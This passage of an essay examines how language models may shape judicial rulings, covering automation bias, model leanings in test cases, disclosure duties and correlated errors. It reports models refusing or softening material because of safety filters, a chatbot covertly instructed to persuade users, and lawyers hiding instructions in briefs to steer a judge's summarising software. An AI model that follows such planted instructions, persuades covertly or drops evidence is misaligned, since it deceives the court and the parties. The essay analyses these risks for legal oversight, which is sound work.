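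People may also follow advice selectively. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc call it selective adherence when people tend to follow an algorithm whose advice matches what they already believe, particularly about a social group. They ran three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first two, with 605 and 904 participants, people followed an algorithm no more than they followed a human expert. In the second, participants were more likely to follow advice that fitted a stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place soon after a scandal over Dutch authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefits, which may have made the civil servants more careful.

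Ben Green and Yiling Chen found a similar pattern in an American experiment on risk scores. Participants followed the algorithm more when it rated a black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk. If judges behave this way, measuring how often they follow a model overall could miss the problem. A judge might reject most of a model's suggestions and still accept, without much checking, the ones that confirm her first impression of a witness.

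### Would written reasons persuade more than a score?

A language model can give a judge several pages of argument, while a risk score is a number or a category. Written arguments probably persuade judges more than scores do, but this is an inference, because the experiments above did not compare the two.

A judge can reject a risk score by pointing to something it leaves out. The Public Safety Assessment does not include a defendant's apology or new job, so a judge who has heard about them has an obvious reason to depart from the score. A language model that has read the whole file may discuss both and still recommend detention. The judge then has to find a flaw in the argument or explain why she weighs the facts differently to reject the recommendation.

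Accepting a model's argument also saves a judge more work than accepting a score. A judge who agrees with a score still has to write her own reasons, but a model's memo may already contain most of a ruling. If she disagrees with the memo, she has to start again, so at the end of a long day she will be strongly tempted to agree. The model's prose is usually fluent and confident even when it gets the law wrong.

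A judge can check a memo's reasons against the cases it cites, which she cannot do with a score alone. Reasons might therefore make careful judges harder to mislead but hurried ones easier, and this difference would be hard to see in an average across judges.

Nielsen and colleagues hypothesize that judges will turn to models mostly in hard cases, where judges are least certain and models may be more likely to fail. This fits Kevin Newsom's account of *Snell*, in which he consulted ChatGPT after thinking about the word "landscaping" for "hours and hours (and hours)". It fits the evidence from Pakistan less well, since most of the prompts there were ordinary requests for information or help with writing. If the hypothesis is right, the low influence of risk scores in routine bail hearings would be weak evidence of how much a model would influence a judge in a difficult appeal.

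### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

The best-supported remedy is for the judge to form her own view before she sees the model's. Agudo and colleagues tested this with wrong advice from an AI system. In the first of their two experiments, 150 people in Spain, none of them chosen for legal experience, judged three defendants after reading seven witness statements about each. All seven pointed the same way, five of them clearly, so participants had enough evidence to see that the advice was wrong. Half saw the advice before giving their own judgment and half saw it afterwards. Across the two experiments, wrong advice made people less accurate, particularly when they saw it first.

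Other experiments had similar results. Green and Chen asked people to predict defendants' behaviour. Those who made a prediction before seeing an algorithm's estimate, and could then revise it, were more accurate than those who saw the estimate first or not at all. Zana Buçinca and colleagues asked people to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. When an AI system gave a wrong answer, people were again more accurate if they had decided before seeing it. Deciding first reduced the effect of the bad advice but did not eliminate it.

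These participants were mostly lay people, and researchers disagree about whether professionals respond differently. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that experienced forecasters relied on an algorithm less than lay people did and were less accurate as a result. Deciding first can also make people too stubborn. In an experiment by Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants who had already made a prediction changed it in only 7% of cases after seeing a program's estimate, though the researchers had told them that the program was right 68% of the time. A judge who writes down a provisional answer should therefore be prepared to change it.

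Quebec's checklist for judges and the Dutch proposal by van den Hurk and Klaar include this step, and the evidence supports them. The step works only if the judge's first view comes from the documents themselves. If she forms it from a model's summary, the model has already influenced her, and anything missing from the summary will be missing from her provisional answer.

Van den Hurk and Klaar also recommend asking a model for the opposing argument. This should help with the problem in Shenzhen, where every argument the judges received supported what they had already decided, but the experiments described here did not test it. A model will produce an opposing argument for almost any position, so a judge learns nothing from receiving one and still has to work out whether it is good. The argument is most useful when it cites a document or precedent that she can read.

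Nielsen and colleagues propose showing judges several answers to the same prompt side by side, with the overlapping parts highlighted, and keeping a copy of everything. A normal chat window shows only one answer, with no sign that the same prompt could have produced others. Newsom did something like this by hand when he collected his thirty answers in *Deleon*. A judge who sees six yes answers and four no answers is less likely to become attached to the first one.

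Their case for such displays rests mainly on argument, and tests on judges would make it much stronger. Researchers could test, for example, whether agreement between the answers makes judges overconfident, since ten answers from one model are not ten independent opinions.

The Pakistani experiment tested training as a remedy on working judges. Judges who were taught how to use the tool asked it fewer open-ended legal questions, which are especially likely to produce hallucinations, and more often used it to improve or summarise text than judges who had the tool but took only the general course. The researchers regard this as a shift towards safer tasks. It probably reduces errors of commission, but more summarising also creates more chances for errors of omission.

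Nielsen and colleagues also suggest addressing that problem by having the software display the whole text of a long document and highlight the most important parts, instead of replacing it with a summary. If the model failed to identify the homeowner's waiver argument as important, page nine would not be highlighted, and a judge who was skimming might still miss the argument. But she would have a chance of noticing it because it would be on the screen.

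## Could a model shift rulings without anyone noticing?

A language model could shift rulings without anyone noticing, although apparently no study has documented this in a real court yet. It could happen in four main ways. The model may be biased. Its developer may change how it answers, through training, hidden instructions or filters. A summary may leave out something that would have changed the judge's mind. A party may put text in a filing that is meant for the judge's software rather than the judge. Researchers have tested for bias in the model much more than for the other three.

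### Wikipedia in Irish judgments

The best evidence that an unacknowledged source can shape judgments comes from a study of Wikipedia rather than language models. *Trial by Internet* (Thompson, Flanagan and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised experiment on the Irish courts. Law students and lecturers wrote Wikipedia articles about 154 decisions of Ireland's Supreme Court, at a time when Wikipedia covered only nine. The researchers paired the decisions by year, area of law and how often courts had cited them, then posted a randomly chosen half of the articles and held back the rest.

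Decisions with a Wikipedia article gained about 0.064 citations a month, an increase of 39% on the earlier average. MIT News' *Study finds Wikipedia influences judicial behavior* gives a lower figure, "more than 20 percent". The gain of 0.064 a month amounts to one extra citation per decision every sixteen months, or about five a month across all 77 decisions. The wording of judgments that cited these decisions also moved closer to the articles, even when the researchers ignored passages the articles had quoted. The extra citations came almost entirely from the High Court, where many cases start and caseloads are heavy.

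Thompson and colleagues argued at first that judges or their clerks must have been reading the Wikipedia articles. Citations that supported the judge's conclusion had increased, while citations to cases the judge declined to follow had not. If the lawyers on both sides had been using Wikipedia, both kinds should have increased. This is limited evidence, because only 2% of citations were of the second kind, so an increase would have been hard to detect. The difference between the two kinds was also not statistically significant at the usual threshold. The published version, *User-Generated Content Shapes Judicial Reasoning* (Thompson, Luo and colleagues, 2024), accepts that some of the influence may have come through lawyers.

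Nobody knows whether any Irish case came out differently. The people who wrote the encyclopedia articles had access to a law library and took care to be accurate. The experiment therefore shows that an anonymous free source can affect which precedents judges cite and how they describe them, but it doesn't show that such a source can lead them to the wrong result. A language model could plausibly have more influence than an encyclopedia, because it answers the judge's own question about the case in front of her.

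### How models decide test cases

Researchers have looked for leanings by giving models cases that human judges had already decided in experiments. *Judge AI*, by the law professor Eric Posner and Shivam Saran, used an appeal by a general convicted of helping an army commit war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. Thirty-one US federal judges had decided it earlier. Some read that the general regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, and others that he publicly mocked the tribunal, though his character was legally irrelevant. The precedent each judge received favoured either upholding or overturning the conviction.

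The judges were more likely to uphold the conviction of the unrepentant general than that of the sympathetic one, and the precedent had no clear effect on them. GPT-4o's rulings depended on the precedent and not on the general's character. The judges and GPT-4o differed most when the general was sympathetic but the precedent was against him. GPT-4o upheld his conviction in all 25 runs, while the judges upheld it about 40% of the time.

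The study of judges was small, with about eight in each of the four versions. Judges upheld the sympathetic general's conviction more often when the precedent favoured overturning it, so chance may have played a large part. GPT-4o also followed precedent less closely than the headline result suggests. It upheld 98% of convictions when the precedent favoured upholding them, and about three-quarters when the precedent favoured overturning them. Posner and Saran suspect a bias towards affirming the lower court. If they are right, a judge who asked this model about a criminal appeal would tend to get an answer that favoured the prosecution, and she could not detect the bias from a single reply.

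Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, then used a more ordinary dispute, which 61 federal judges had decided in another experiment. A passenger suffers $750,000 worth of pain, disfigurement and similar harm in a car accident. Nebraska law would give her the full amount, but Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000. The accident happens in one of these states, and the driver and passenger both live in the other. Courts in Wyoming applied the law of the place where the accident happened. Courts in South Dakota applied the law of the state with "the most significant relationship" to the dispute, which the experiment's designers took to be the state where both people lived.

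| Who decided | Followed the law, as the designers defined it |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

The 52% figure is probably unfair to the judges, who had 50 minutes and no clerks. Posner and Saran also think South Dakota's test leaves room for a judge to choose the other state's law. Neither the judges nor any of the models favoured the more sympathetic party this time, which is another reason for caution about the war crimes result.

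GPT-4.1's result is the most worrying for courts. The model followed the law in every South Dakota case and in no Wyoming case, which produced a 50% score that looks like guessing. It seems to have applied the law of the state where both people lived, whatever the local rule was. A South Dakota court that tested GPT-4.1 on such disputes would have found no errors, even though a Wyoming court that relied on it would have been wrong every time.

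### Is stricter rule-following an improvement?

The newest models in these experiments followed legal rules more strictly than the judges did. Whether that makes them better depends partly on how strictly judges should follow rules, which is an old disagreement. Formalists think judges should apply the law as it stands, while legal realists say judges do, and sometimes should, depart from a rule that would produce an unjust result.

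In the accident case, the judges chose Kansas law, which caps compensation, 31% of the time, although the law as the designers defined it called for the cap 46% of the time. Many of them apparently disliked denying full compensation to a badly injured woman. If they had all followed a model like GPT-5, about 15 more passengers in every 100 would have lost $500,000 each. Each of those rulings would have looked correct, so the passengers would have had no reason to suspect that software had changed the pattern of rulings.

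Formalists would call this an improvement, since a legislature had set the cap and the passenger's award should not depend on which judge she gets. *Judge AI* cites some evidence for their view. New York judges setting bail were supposed to consider only whether a defendant would fail to return to court, but many also considered how serious the crime was. A 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that using an algorithm to predict risk could cut jailing by 41.9% with no increase in crime.

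Posner and Saran lean toward the opposite view. In the war crimes case, GPT-4o decided much as a group of law students had, and they argue that anyone who thinks it judged better than the professionals must think the same of the students. That conclusion is not so absurd, because students could be better at ignoring a defendant's personality, which is one part of judging, and still be worse judges overall.

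A stronger realist argument is that departures from a rule can improve the law, provided judges make them openly. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down caps on this kind of damages, and the Kansas court did so in 2019, after the judges had taken part in the experiment. It ruled that the cap violated the right to a jury trial, and anybody could criticise that reason. None of the judges in the war crimes case mentioned sympathy in their written explanations. If sympathy influenced them, the parties in a real case would have had as little chance to object to it as to a model's hidden leaning.

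A model that reliably states what a rule requires is useful to a judge who then asks whether she has a lawful reason to depart from the rule. The model does more harm if she stops at its answer, because she may never notice that she had a choice.

### Victims, prestige and gender

Average results can hide leanings for or against particular kinds of people. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) tested five models on stories that differed in one detail. In one story, a student lends a classmate her iPad, and in some versions the classmate breaks it. In an earlier experiment, people rated someone's character about half a point higher on a nine-point scale when she had suffered harm, although the harm revealed nothing about her character. The models raised their ratings by 0.5 to 1.9 points.

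Prestige mattered less to most models than to people. In Liu's human benchmark, a prestigious company had to pay three times as much as an ordinary one for the same discrimination. One model matched that, and the others had the prestigious company pay about 1.6 to 2.1 times as much. An expert witness's university also made less difference to the models than to people. But the models' answers varied widely between runs, with one model's awards in the discrimination case ranging from $8 million to $35 million. Liu ran each version only ten times, so the small differences may be chance, and rating a student's character is very different from reaching a verdict.

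Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLMs*, asked four models how a divorcing Czech couple should share the care of their children. They named the parents Adam and Eve in one version and Parent 1 and Parent 2 in another, and varied which of them had behaved badly. GPT-5 nano gave Adam the children 2% of the time on average when he had repeatedly hurt his wife, and gave Eve 22% when she had repeatedly hurt her husband. With neutral labels, the parent in Adam's position got 15% and the one in Eve's position got 5%, so the names seem to have reversed which of the two got more time.

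This is the most striking of many comparisons, and Eve's results varied widely over 20 runs. For several other problems, such as losing sleep to computer games, GPT-5 nano's results for the two parents were almost the same. Harašta and colleagues call their findings preliminary, and they tested small, cheap models of the kind a member of the public might use. The method is still useful for courts, since any court could swap the parents' names in its old custody cases and see whether the tool's answers change.

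A model's leaning may also depend on the role a user gives it. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 models play jurors with different backgrounds and political views, and collected 432,000 decisions. The simulated jurors were generally harsher towards defendants whose backgrounds were the opposite of their own. Some court tools can imitate a judge's writing from samples. Wu did not test these tools, but they might also pick up some of the judge's sympathies, and she would be unlikely to notice because the draft would sound like her.

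### What a developer can change

A developer can change how a model answers without telling its users. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Users noticed because the subject was out of place. A slight preference for landlords in answers about leases would be much harder to notice.

A developer could shift rulings without intending to. Posner and Saran told GPT-4o that real judges are influenced by sympathy and that it should take sympathy into account, but the general's character still made no significant difference. They suggest that the developer may have trained the model to respect the rule of law, or that the model may have learned from textbooks and opinions the official account of judging, in which judges simply apply rules. If the first explanation is right, the developer has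 taken a side in the argument between formalists and realists for every judge who uses its product.

Safety filters can also have side effects. In one of Liu's stories, a man sexually assaults a woman he has met at a party. Three of the five models never gave a usable rating of her character in up to 30 attempts, probably in part because their developers had restricted how they discuss such crimes. A judge would notice an outright refusal, but she might not notice if a model summarised a victim's testimony and softened or skipped the details that proved the charge.

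The best evidence on deliberate influence is more reassuring. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla recruited 3,160 American voters to use a chatbot they had built. For eight weeks, some of them used a version secretly instructed to argue against their views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. This moved support by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved it by 21 points.

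The covert version failed partly because it brought up basic income in only 3.4% of conversations. Four in ten users never saw the subject mentioned, and when it did come up, the chatbot usually wrote only a sentence or two. Users were also slightly more likely to suspect that this chatbot was biased, and less willing to recommend it.

A judge who asks about a case raises the subject herself and wants a full answer, so another part of the same study is closer to her situation. Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had instructions either to be balanced or to present social media favourably. The slanted version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the eight weeks of covert influence and a little under half that of the open argument. More than half of the effect remained three weeks later.

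Even this probably overstates the danger in an ordinary lawsuit. The people in the study heard only from the chatbot, while a judge also hears from lawyers on both sides, who are paid to point out weaknesses. The risk is more worrying when one side has no lawyer. Velez and colleagues tested only instructions added to a finished model, and a company that built a slant into the training might have a larger effect.

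Covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outside auditors could find it by sending the same prompts over time and comparing the answers. For courts, this would work only if auditors could test the version that judges use, because a private court product may have different instructions from the public one.

### What a summary leaves out

There is much less evidence on whether summaries shift rulings by leaving things out. Posner and Saran mention a study by Heddaya and colleagues in which GPT-4's summaries of US Supreme Court opinions rivalled experts' in clarity, accuracy and legal style. That is encouraging, but an opinion already has a clear structure and a conclusion. A judge needs summaries of briefs and testimony before reaching a conclusion, when nobody yet knows which details will matter.

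In *Judge AI*, some newer models responded to the general's character in the war crimes case, while GPT-4o did not. The trial judgment was too long for GPT-4o, so Posner and Saran had it summarise the judgment and the precedent. The newer models could read everything, and the paper suggests that the summaries had probably left out the subtle details that made the general sympathetic. But the difference must have some other cause, because according to the paper's own description of the experiment, those details were only in the agreed facts and the parties' briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

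Researchers could test this without much difficulty by giving one group of judges the full briefs and another group AI summaries of them, then comparing the rulings. They could also plant a decisive argument in an unexpected place, such as a footnote, and count how many judges in each group addressed it. The danger is plausible, but nobody has measured it yet.

### Text written for the judge's software

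A party could also try to influence the judge's model directly by hiding instructions in a brief. Software can read text that a person looking at the page would not notice, so a lawyer could use such text to tell any program that summarises the brief to stress her client's arguments or play down the other side's. Some courts take this possibility seriously, and Quebec's checklist for judges includes looking for hidden instructions. There seems to be little evidence of how often parties try this or how well it works on the products courts use.

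A message to the model that a lawyer hides in a filing would be a private communication by a party, even though both sides receive the document. Unlike a model's answer, the message comes from a person, who wrote it on behalf of one party to influence the decision. The ban exists so that the other side can respond, and her opponent cannot respond to text she has hidden from him, even if she says that she filed it openly and he was free to look for it. Addressing the message to a program does not excuse her either. If she had slipped a note into the papers asking the judge's clerk to leave out her opponent's best case, the fact that the judge never saw the note would be no excuse.

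The judge in such a case has received the message inadvertently, so a rule like Nebraska's would require her to tell both parties about it, but she would have to discover it first. A court could make that easier by having its software display all the text it extracts from a filing, so staff can compare it with the visible page.

Lawyers may also tailor the visible text of a brief to software. Clear headings and an early summary are unobjectionable, since they help human readers too. A brief that repeats one argument six times because its author believes that models give weight to repetition is harder to judge. Liu cites research suggesting that models used as evaluators favour longer answers and are affected by the order of what they read. The opposing lawyer can see a repetitive brief and complain about it, so it is not a private communication, but it could still distort a model's summary.

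### Shared errors and scattered errors

A model that makes no more mistakes than human judges can still do more damage if its mistakes are all alike. Suppose courts in each of two states decide 10,000 disputes a year about whether a tenant gave proper notice, and get 1,000 wrong. In the first state, judges make their own mistakes, so about 500 tenants and 500 landlords lose cases they should have won. In the second, judges rely on one model that misreads the law on notice by text message, and all 1,000 people who wrongly lose are tenants.

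The errors in the first state are also easier to discover, because similar cases come out differently and a tenant's lawyer can point to a ruling that went the other way. In the second state, similar cases come out the same, which lawyers would normally take as a sign that the law is settled. Large landlords, who bring hundreds of cases, might learn what the model tends to get wrong, but a tenant with one case would not.

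Appeals catch independent errors much better than shared ones. Suppose trial judges decide 10,000 cases, every case is appealed to a panel of three judges who decide by majority, and each judge is wrong 10% of the time. The trial judges get 1,000 cases wrong. If all the judges' errors are independent, the panel is wrong only when at least two of its members are. The chance that exactly two are wrong is 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 2.7%, and the chance that all three are is 0.1%, so appeals reduce the number of wrong results to 280. If all three appeal judges follow the same model as the trial judge and it repeats its errors, the appeals correct nothing and 1,000 results stay wrong.

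Real courts would fall in between, because judges do not follow models blindly and a model may answer differently the second time. But asking the same model again adds little. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that ten copies of one model, forecasting the answers to 50 questions, were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Together they were right 67.6% of the time, slightly less often than a single copy.

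An appeals court could use a model from another company, but this may help less than it seems. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, since an event nobody expected will make every forecaster wrong in the same direction. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models.

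Legal questions may also differ from forecasts. Jonathan Choi found almost no agreement among eight models about the meaning of legal texts. In the Wyoming accident cases, GPT-4.1 was always wrong and GPT-5 always right, although the same company made both. An appeals court using GPT-5 would have had a good chance of catching the errors of a trial court using GPT-4.1. Appeal judges would be wise to use a different model from the trial court, or none, on the point under appeal, but they can choose a different one only if they know which one the trial judge used.

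Courts may drift towards a single model even if each chooses carefully. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises work by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, who showed mathematically that a shared scoring system can look like the best choice to each decision-maker and still make society worse off, because its failures are correlated. A presiding judge who picks the most accurate product on the market has done nothing wrong, but if every other court picks it too, all of them are exposed to the same remaining errors.

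Shared errors are at least easier to fix once somebody finds them. A court system has to correct a thousand judges one at a time if they misread a rule in different ways, but if they all relied on one model, its developer can correct the error for future cases with a single update. A court that kept logs could also search them for past rulings the error affected.

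## Must a judge tell the parties?

American conduct rules impose no general duty on judges to tell the parties that they consulted a language model. Whether a judge must disclose a particular exchange depends on which of the rules' older categories it falls into.

| If the exchange counts as | What the judge owes the parties |
|---|---|
| Legal research | Nothing |
| A discussion with court staff | Nothing |
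| Advice from a disinterested expert on the law | Under the Model Code, advance notice of the adviser and the subject, and a chance to object and respond |
| Judicial notice of a fact about the case | Under the federal rule, a chance to be heard on whether to notice it, if a party asks in time |
| A forbidden communication that the judge received inadvertently | Prompt notice of its substance, and a chance to respond |
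| The judge's own investigation of the facts | The judge may not do it, and telling the parties afterwards does not make it proper |

Suppose the judge in the roofer's case asks a model whether a builder who comes back to repair a roof gives up a thirty-day deadline for complaints. She can keep the answer to herself if asking the model counts as research, but she should tell both sides before asking if the model counts as an outside expert. Courts have not settled which it is, so she decides privately, and calling it research is the easiest choice for her. The roofer cannot dispute that choice because he does not know she consulted a model.

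French judges have less discretion, since they must invite the parties to comment on any new legal ground they raise, whatever its source. They do not have to say that a language model suggested it. The parties can therefore answer the argument but may never learn that it came from a model. Much of the disagreement about disclosure is over whether they should be told this too.

### What courts ask of their judges

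English judges generally don't have to tell the parties that they consulted a language model. Under the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), they are "not generally obliged to describe the research or preparatory work" behind a judgment. The guidance gives parties no right to demand this information, but a judge may volunteer it. Whittaker reports in *AI use in the courts* that Christopher McNall repeated the guidance's statement in his tax ruling, then disclosed his use of Copilot anyway because he thought it "appropriate, in this case".

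The same guidance treats lawyers the same way. If they use AI responsibly, they normally have no reason to mention it, though this depends on the context. *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?*, however, describes a growing number of standing orders in which individual American judges require litigants, but not themselves, to disclose their use of generative AI and certify that they checked the results. Yet an opponent and a judge can both catch a lawyer's false citation, while only an appeals court can catch a judge's, and only if somebody appeals.

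The Pennsylvania Judicial Ethics Advisory Board finds that judges currently have no duty to disclose their use of language models. It advises chambers to keep track of that use, partly because the state Supreme Court has warned in its policy that judges and staff may have to disclose it. Without a record, a judge may be unable to answer later questions about how she used a model in a ruling.

The interim guidance that the Administrative Office of the United States Courts (2025) described to the Senate recommends that federal judges consider whether to disclose AI use, to whom, and whether disclosure fits with confidentiality and their other obligations. Dixon and colleagues add that local rules may already require disclosure, so the answer could differ from court to court.

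Colombia and Brazil are more definite. Colombia's Constitutional Court expects judges to make clear where they used AI and for what. Brazil's National Council of Justice lets judges choose whether to mention generative AI in a decision it helped to draft, but its 2025 rules require the court's own system to log the use automatically.

### A footnote in a Texas election case

Xavier Rodriguez, a federal trial judge in San Antonio, has been unusually open about his use of AI. An appeals court mentioned that use when it overturned one of his rulings. The case concerned a 2021 Texas law that makes it a crime to pay people to seek votes in person when the voter's mail ballot is present. Rodriguez had found the ban too vague and an unconstitutional restriction on speech, and barred officials from enforcing it.

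The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, reversed him in February 2026. Jones (2026) wrote in *La Union del Pueblo Entero v. Abbott* that "shoddy hypothetical analysis is not what our federalist system requires." She objected that he had relied on imagined cases, such as whether a glass of water for a volunteer counts as payment.

Her footnote to that sentence cites a *Wall Street Journal* interview in which, by her account, Rodriguez explained how he had used AI "as an adjunct to his work on some aspects of a case" about Texas election law. "Whether it was this case is uncertain," she conceded. She then quoted Senator Grassley's view that AI must not replace legal judgment, and added that the public must not "perceive that federal judges outsource our judgment to AI tools". Jones did not directly accuse Rodriguez of outsourcing his judgment, and her legal reasons for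 reversing him do not depend on that claim. But a reader who reaches the footnote straight after "shoddy" will probably connect that criticism with his use of AI.

The interview does not support that connection. Patrick Zeller, a lawyer at JetStream, quotes the relevant passage in *5th Circuit Footnote Insinuates Dist. Court Judge Rodriguez Improperly Used AI*. Rodriguez and his clerks worked on the case for ten months and issued a 140-page opinion. He then ran the same evidence through an AI tool "out of curiosity", and it produced a first draft within minutes. David Horrigan made the same objection in *Legaltech News*, according to eDiscovery Today's *David Horrigan Highlights the Erroneous Thinking of a Luddite Judge* (2026). None of these critics is neutral. Zeller works for an AI company, and Horrigan and the blog's author, Doug Austin, both disclose professional ties to Rodriguez. But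 they are right that Rodriguez used the tool after he had issued the opinion.

Rodriguez confirms in his own article, *Judging AI* (2025), that the experiment involved this case and that he tested the tool's drafting only after publishing his ruling on the ban. He did use one of its summaries, about voting from a parked car, as a "launching point" for finding evidence. He doesn't say when, but he writes in a note that he tested the tool's generative features after that ruling, so the summary probably helped with other parts of the litigation. The glass of water example could have come from the trial, where witnesses had been unsure whether water bottles, T-shirts or help with parking might count as compensation.

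No disclosure rule could have made Rodriguez mention the draft in his ruling, because he had not yet asked for it when he ruled. But a general duty to disclose would have helped him, because the lack of any disclosure in his ruling would then have been good evidence that he had not consulted a language model before issuing it. An appeals court can't draw that inference where disclosure is voluntary.

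He wrote in the article that he did not use generative AI to draft orders and would not "currently" do so. But by April 2026 he was one of three judges who told Minnesota Lawyer (2026) that they use AI to help draft rulings, though not to decide them. He also described uploading everything in a hypothetical age discrimination case and asking the tool to identify statements that appear discriminatory. He had good reason to reconsider as the tools improved, but a litigant before him today cannot tell from these general statements whether AI helped with the ruling in their case.

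### Should judges have to disclose?

The strongest reason for disclosure is the parties' right to answer. Lee (2026), in *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision*, notes that Canada's Charter guarantees anyone charged with an offence a hearing before an independent tribunal, meaning a judge free of outside influence. A defendant can hardly object to a model's influence if nobody tells her about it.

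Disclosure also helps people find errors, but mostly the less obvious ones. Lawyers can discover an invented case by looking it up, whether or not the judge mentions AI. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) reports that lawyers found such errors in the orders of a Mississippi judge whose injunction the Fifth Circuit vacated in October 2026. Omissions are harder to notice. If the homeowner in the roofing dispute loses and the ruling never mentions her waiver argument, she may assume that the judge thought it too weak to discuss. If she knows that the judge worked from a summary, she can ask whether it included page nine.

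If a judge doesn't disclose using a language model, lawyers have to guess whether one was used. Lebovits gives advice on identifying possible AI use in judicial opinions. The English guidance lists signs for judges to look for in litigants' documents, including unfamiliar citations, American spelling and a leftover prompt. Such signs can reveal careless use, but a judge who removes them may still have relied heavily on the model.

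The effect on public trust is harder to predict. Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan who now runs the American Arbitration Association, wants judges to tell readers which tool they used and what they asked it. She suggests in the association's *The Future of Generative AI in Courts* that people without legal training would find Kevin Newsom's use of ChatGPT in *Snell* sensible. Amy Cyphert, a law professor, told Axios that AI could undermine confidence in the courts when it is already at a historic low. Both could be right, since disclosure might make a particular ruling look worse to people who dislike AI and still be better for trust than letting them find out later.

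The main argument against disclosure is that judges need to think in private. They do not publish their notes, their clerks' memos or their discarded drafts. A judge who asks a model for the best case against her provisional view is testing her own reasoning. If she had to publish the exchange, the losing side would quote her doubts against her, and she might stop asking for counterarguments.

Ball and his co-author Lynne Liberato would leave most internal use undisclosed. They suggest that judges consider disclosure in the rare cases where a model's language "substantively shapes" a decision. That test protects private deliberation, but wording is the wrong criterion, because a model can change a result without contributing a word to the ruling, for example by failing to find a precedent. Disclosure would fit the purpose of the older rules better if it depended on whether the model supplied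 material that the parties had not seen and that could affect the outcome. That test would still not cover omissions, so judges who rely on summaries should probably disclose that too.

Disclosure could also lead to tactical appeals, in which the losing party attacks the judge's use of AI because the ruling itself is sound. Appeals courts can limit this by asking whether the exchange could have affected the result, as they do with many other procedural mistakes. Disclosure can also protect the judge. In *Holsclaw*, the Supreme Court of Tennessee let the judge stay on the case partly because she had promptly disclosed her telephone call.

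Rodriguez's experience supports a different objection, that judges who speak openly get punished for it. A reader of eDiscovery Today commented that criticism like Jones's footnote is one reason for continuing "fear and aversion to AI use", even for harmless purposes. Other judges may well have decided it is safer to say nothing. This objection is serious when disclosure is voluntary, because only the judges who disclose face criticism, but it is much weaker against a rule that requires every judge to disclose.

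Rodriguez thinks that judges, not court administrators, should decide how far to trust AI, because a judge who accepts its answers uncritically risks her reputation and more reversals on appeal. But those risks restrain her only if somebody can find out what she did, so his argument is stronger if judges disclose their use of AI.

### What should a disclosure contain?

A bare statement that the judge used AI would not help the parties much. Rodriguez's experiment shows why they also need to know the tool and its version, the prompt, the output, and the point in the ruling that the output affected.

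He used a document platform called Merlin, which ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet at the time and has since added other models, so anyone who knew only the platform's name could not repeat the test.

The prompt mattered even more. He first asked for a legal opinion on the free-speech challenge to the ban and got twelve pages, of which two or three were relevant. He then asked for examples of witnesses' "difficulties and confusion" with the ban, and for conclusions "showing how" it had limited the plaintiffs' speech. The tool produced a list of cancelled events and puzzled witnesses. This was harmless because he ran the test after deciding the case, and he acknowledges that he built some of his own judgments into the prompt. If a judge did the same before deciding, the state's lawyers would need to see the prompt as well as the list, because the list alone could pass for a neutral survey of evidence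 that happened to favour one side.

The parties should also know which documents the judge uploaded. Merlin produced 1,685 summaries of the case material and wrote its first answer from them. It applied strict scrutiny, as the plaintiffs wanted, which is a demanding test for restrictions on speech. Rodriguez had chosen the same test, but he suspects that the tool did so simply because the plaintiffs had filed more briefs.

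The judge's account of which point the model affected is the least reliable part of the disclosure, since people often misjudge how much an algorithm has influenced them. It still helps the parties know where to look, and they can compare it with the full exchange.

In the roofing case, the judge might disclose all this to the parties in four sentences. She would tell them that she asked a model, identified by name and version, whether later repairs waive a deadline for complaints, and that she uploaded nothing. She would add that the model listed four cases, that she has read them, and that she may rely on one that neither side cited. She would attach the full exchange. If she sent this a week before ruling, each side could answer in a page. McNall named his tool and the task in a postscript, but the parties received it with the decision, when it was too late to comment.

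Judges don't need to tell the parties about every use of AI. The ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI* reports that Scott Schlegel, an appeals judge in Louisiana, sees no problem with judges using it to proofread or edit draft opinions. Notices about minor edits would make the important notices easy to miss. For editing, a log in the court's files would normally be enough, as long as an appeals court could ask for it.

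A judge's chatbot log has to be kept until any appeal. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary advises English judges who use public chatbots to turn off the chat history where they can, after which the company should permanently delete the conversations within about a month. This makes sense for confidentiality, but many appeals take longer than a month. A judge can meet both needs by saving a copy on the court's own system before the company deletes the original.

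## What happens when a judge's use of AI spoils a ruling?

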